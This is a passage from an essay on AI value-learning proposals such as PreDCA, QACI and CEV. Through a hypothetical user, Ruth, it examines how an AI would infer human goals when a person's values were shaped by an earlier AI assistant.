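Each imagined Ruth starts on the same morning and remembers none of the earlier runs, so she knows about them only from the file. This puts her in much the same position as Otto, though QACI's designers don't make the comparison. Her thinking can only be as good as her notes. If each handover has a 1% chance of a serious misunderstanding, a chain of 100 has only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Ruth could ask the AI to run fifty chains with different prompts and compare the results, which would catch many random slips but not an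 assumption she makes in every run.

### Looking for whoever could have stopped the AI

PreDCA, proposed by the AI researcher Kosoy, requires neither a recording nor a special day. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and the AI uses these steps to work out who its user is. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains them as follows:

1. **Detection.** The AI looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. The person who pressed the start button is one. So is that person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.
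2. **Classification.** The AI uses a rough model of what a human is to exclude the others. It can also look for an agent whose actions reach it very quickly, perhaps because they are in the same room.
3. **Assistance.** The AI infers what the user wants from what the user did before the AI existed, and then helps them get it.

PreDCA treats a person as a program that the physical world is running. Soto gives the example of a robot that moves left if a program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. If the AI's picture of the world changes with the program's output in this way, the world must be running that program. The AI then has to work out which programs are pursuing goals and what those goals are.

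This is difficult because any behaviour fits some goal, if only the goal of doing exactly that. In another of Soto's examples, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. She may want those four things in that order, or she may just want red things. The AI gives a goal credit if few other ways of acting would have achieved it as well, and deducts credit if the goal is complicated. In a simplified form, the score is

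−log<sub>2</sub> *p* − *K*,

where *p* is the share of possible ways of acting that would do at least as well, and *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Suppose that Alice chooses among 16 kinds of food each time, that only those four are red, and that describing "red things" takes 3 bits. These numbers are invented.

| Possible goal | Share of random picks that do as well | Credit | Deduction | Score |
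|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 1 in 256 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Those four foods in that order | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The AI therefore concludes that Alice wants red things. It can predict that she would take a radish, although it has never seen her offered one.

The user never has to report any wishes to the AI, so the AI has no report to tamper with. Changing the user's wishes wouldn't help the AI either, because only the wishes the user had before the AI's influence count.

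Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, revised the proposal as "superimitation", in which an AI pursues the same goals as its user but much more effectively. The AI starts in a room with the user. It watches the user through a camera, and the user can see everything it outputs, so the causal loop between them is shorter and tighter than the AI's loop with anyone else. The AI considers many hypotheses about the world and discards any in which it finds no user or more than one. The proposal is still informal, and Kosoy leaves extending it from one user to a group as an exercise for the reader.

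Many people doubt that humans have a well-defined utility function. Kosoy replies that the sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, since it is unclear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still use the concept. Similarly, asking whether an AI is good for us makes sense only if we treat ourselves as having values. This reply is reasonable, but Kosoy points out that an AI could infer a utility function more or less perfectly only from an ideally effective agent. With anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater skill.

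Soto lists further conditions for PreDCA to work. The mathematics has to give common-sense answers about real people, and serving the wishes of people alive now has to leave room for later moral development, unless fixing their values turns out to be acceptable. An AI that looks for its maker might also conclude that it is in a simulation and that its user is whoever runs it. Because the AI favours simple hypotheses, and this one can be simpler than a true description of a complicated world, it could then serve the imagined wishes of somebody who doesn't exist.

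### Ruth's old assistant

The proposals are all designed to exclude the new AI's influence, but Ruth has spent twenty years with an older AI. None of them covers a user like her, so what follows extends them to her case.

The result of Christiano's method depends on whether Ruth uses the assistant while someone records her. If she does, the simplest model that reproduces her replies also has to reproduce the assistant's drafts. If she doesn't, the model represents only Ruth, but she has already learned to put career before family. The modelled person also has a computer, and someone has to choose its software. If it includes an assistant, she might spend several centuries accepting drafts. Otherwise, she would have plenty of time to relearn how to weigh things for herself, though she might never see a reason to change how much weight she gives to career and family.

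Under QACI, an imagined Ruth opens a file that asks for a utility function representing human values. She pastes the question into her assistant, as she does with every difficult question. The AI then works out what the assistant would have said and adopts that as its goal. The designers could prevent this by removing the assistant from the scenario, but they would have a reason to keep it, since Ruth, a bookkeeper, probably couldn't write the answer in formal mathematics by herself. A mathematician wouldn't need that help, but might have relied on an assistant just as much when thinking about what matters. Adding more users to the experiment, as the proposal allows, would help only if they hadn't all used similar assistants.

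Under PreDCA, the old assistant could itself count as a precursor. It could have prevented the new AI from existing if Ruth asked it whether to start the new AI and would have taken its advice, or if it wrote an essential part of the new AI's code. This does little harm by itself, because Kosoy lists other AIs, along with aliens and animals, among the agents that the new AI shouldn't simply imitate. The new AI would have to exclude the assistant just as it excludes the cat.

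The assistant is harder to exclude if Ruth communicates with the new AI through it, for example if it summarises the new AI's messages and drafts her replies. The assistant reacts in a fraction of a second, whereas Ruth takes minutes, so the test of the tightest causal loop favours the assistant. A good model of what a human is might correct this. But if the new AI still finds two possible users, the rule requires it to discard the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis is true in this case.

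The new AI might also fail to separate Ruth from her assistant. Kosoy asks where to draw the boundary around a person. A person's inputs and outputs could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, and they might even include inner speech. Kosoy hopes that a mathematical test for agents will settle this. But the test looks for programs that pursue goals effectively, and Ruth may pursue hers more effectively with the assistant than without it. The AI could therefore identify the pair as one agent, as a defender of the extended mind might, and infer a utility function that is partly the assistant's.

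### Choosing the cut-off date

The simplest way to exclude the old assistant would be to consult Ruth as she was before it influenced her. Each proposal already has a cut-off after which nothing the person does can change the goal. The cut-off is the end of the recording in Christiano's original method, the end of the day in QACI, and the moment the AI begins to influence the user in PreDCA. Designers could try to set it at the moment any AI began to influence Ruth.

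That is possible only if enough evidence survives. A recording or a QACI day has to take place before the cut-off, so if nobody arranged one when Ruth was 40, it is too late now that she is 60. PreDCA could in principle work without one, because it infers what she was like from its model of the physical world. In practice, it would have to reconstruct the Ruth of twenty years ago from old letters, other people's memories and whatever traces remain in her brain.

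A late date has the opposite problem, because it includes more of the assistant's influence. Suppose that Ruth's weight on career rose by 0.01 a year, from 0.5 to 0.7, over her twenty years with the assistant. With the facts about the two jobs corrected, as in the earlier comparison, the large firm wins only if the weight is above 0.625. A cut-off after twelve years favours the small firm by 5.52 to 5.48, and a cut-off after thirteen years favours the large firm by the same margin, although Ruth would have noticed no difference between one year and the next.

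This seems to favour an early date, but people also learn things worth keeping. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming an AI to maximise glorious deaths in battle. CEV is meant to be a procedure that even they could have used without ruining the future, because it would give them facts and arguments they lacked. If it works, choosing an early date loses less than it seems to, because the AI can restore much of what people learned after that date.

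The AI can't so easily restore what people came to care about through experience. At 40, Ruth had not yet seen the hospice staff look after her father. The AI could tell the 40-year-old Ruth everything about hospices, including how her father would die, and she still might not feel the gratitude that later made her want to give the hospice money. An AI could simulate her living through those years, but then it would have to decide whether she had an AI assistant during them.

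An early cut-off date also excludes everyone born after it, and more than a billion people are born every ten years. They could be given a later date, but they are also the most likely to have grown up with an assistant. If the cut-off were the same for everyone, children would have to live in a future based entirely on their elders' wishes.

Designers could instead consult Ruth at both ages and act only where the two agree. This would protect the earlier Ruth from the assistant, but it would also let her block anything the later one had learned to want. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He is discussing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at a CEV's results and answer only yes or no before the AI acted on them. He points out that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial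 marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thought a Last Judge might still be necessary but would be difficult to set up safely.

The younger and older Ruth could at least explain themselves to each other. If the younger Ruth heard about the hospice, she might accept the later wish even without sharing the gratitude. If she heard that her career had come to matter a little more to her every year, for no reason the older Ruth could name, she might object. The older Ruth could reply that people's priorities often change this way. But the conversation would separate the changes she can defend from those that simply happened to her, which we can't do by choosing a single date to locate her will.

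### One person with several assistants

No date works for the girl who has talked to an assistant since she was four, because she had few settled views before then. Rather than look for a version of her without any influence, an AI could compare versions with different influences:

1. It models how she would have developed with each of several assistants, and with none.
2. It extrapolates what each version would want if she knew more and had thought for longer.
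3. It relies on the wishes that all the versions share and treats the others as possible effects of the assistant.

None of the three proposals includes this comparison. Yudkowsky suggests something similar for a CEV, which might survey many possible starting procedures and their endpoints to see whether one stands out as best. But his comparison covers ways of extrapolating people and leaves out the different assistants they might have grown up with.

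The method could settle some of Ruth's decisions about job offers but not others. Suppose her weight on career would have been 0.70, 0.65, 0.50 or 0.40, depending on which of four assistants she had used. The first two versions of Ruth choose the large firm and the other two choose the small one, so the AI should leave that decision to her. If a third firm offered a job that scored only 3 for career and 2 for family, all four versions would turn it down. The AI could then be fairly confident that her dislike of that job didn't come from a particular assistant.

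The AI couldn't conclude that the dislike came from Ruth, because assistants from different companies often have similar leanings. Including a version of Ruth who had no assistant would help, but if everyone around her used one, she would still absorb its views from them. To rule that out, the AI would have to imagine a different society as well as a different Ruth, which would make its predictions much less reliable.

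Someone would also have to choose which assistants to include. A company that wanted its product's values to count as constant could argue for including only assistants similar to its own. But including very strange assistants could rule out too much. If one taught people to enjoy pain, even the wish to avoid pain might not count as constant. And if the AI modelled whole childhoods in enough detail, the imagined girls might be people with interests of their own, and the test would have made some of them spend their lives with a bad assistant.

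The most serious problem is that much of what people care about depends on chance. Suppose only one of the assistants would have suggested the violin to the girl when she was seven. In that version of her life, she plays every evening at thirty, and she met her husband in an orchestra. The other versions of her don't play and have never met him. If the AI relied only on what all the versions of her share, it would take into account her wish for food and company but not her music or her marriage.

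A better use of the comparison would be to find wishes that need a closer look. The AI could tell her that she took up the violin because of an assistant, and that other versions of her would have been content never to play. She would probably still want to play. If she learned that only this assistant would have led her to distrust her sister, she might want to reconsider that distrust.
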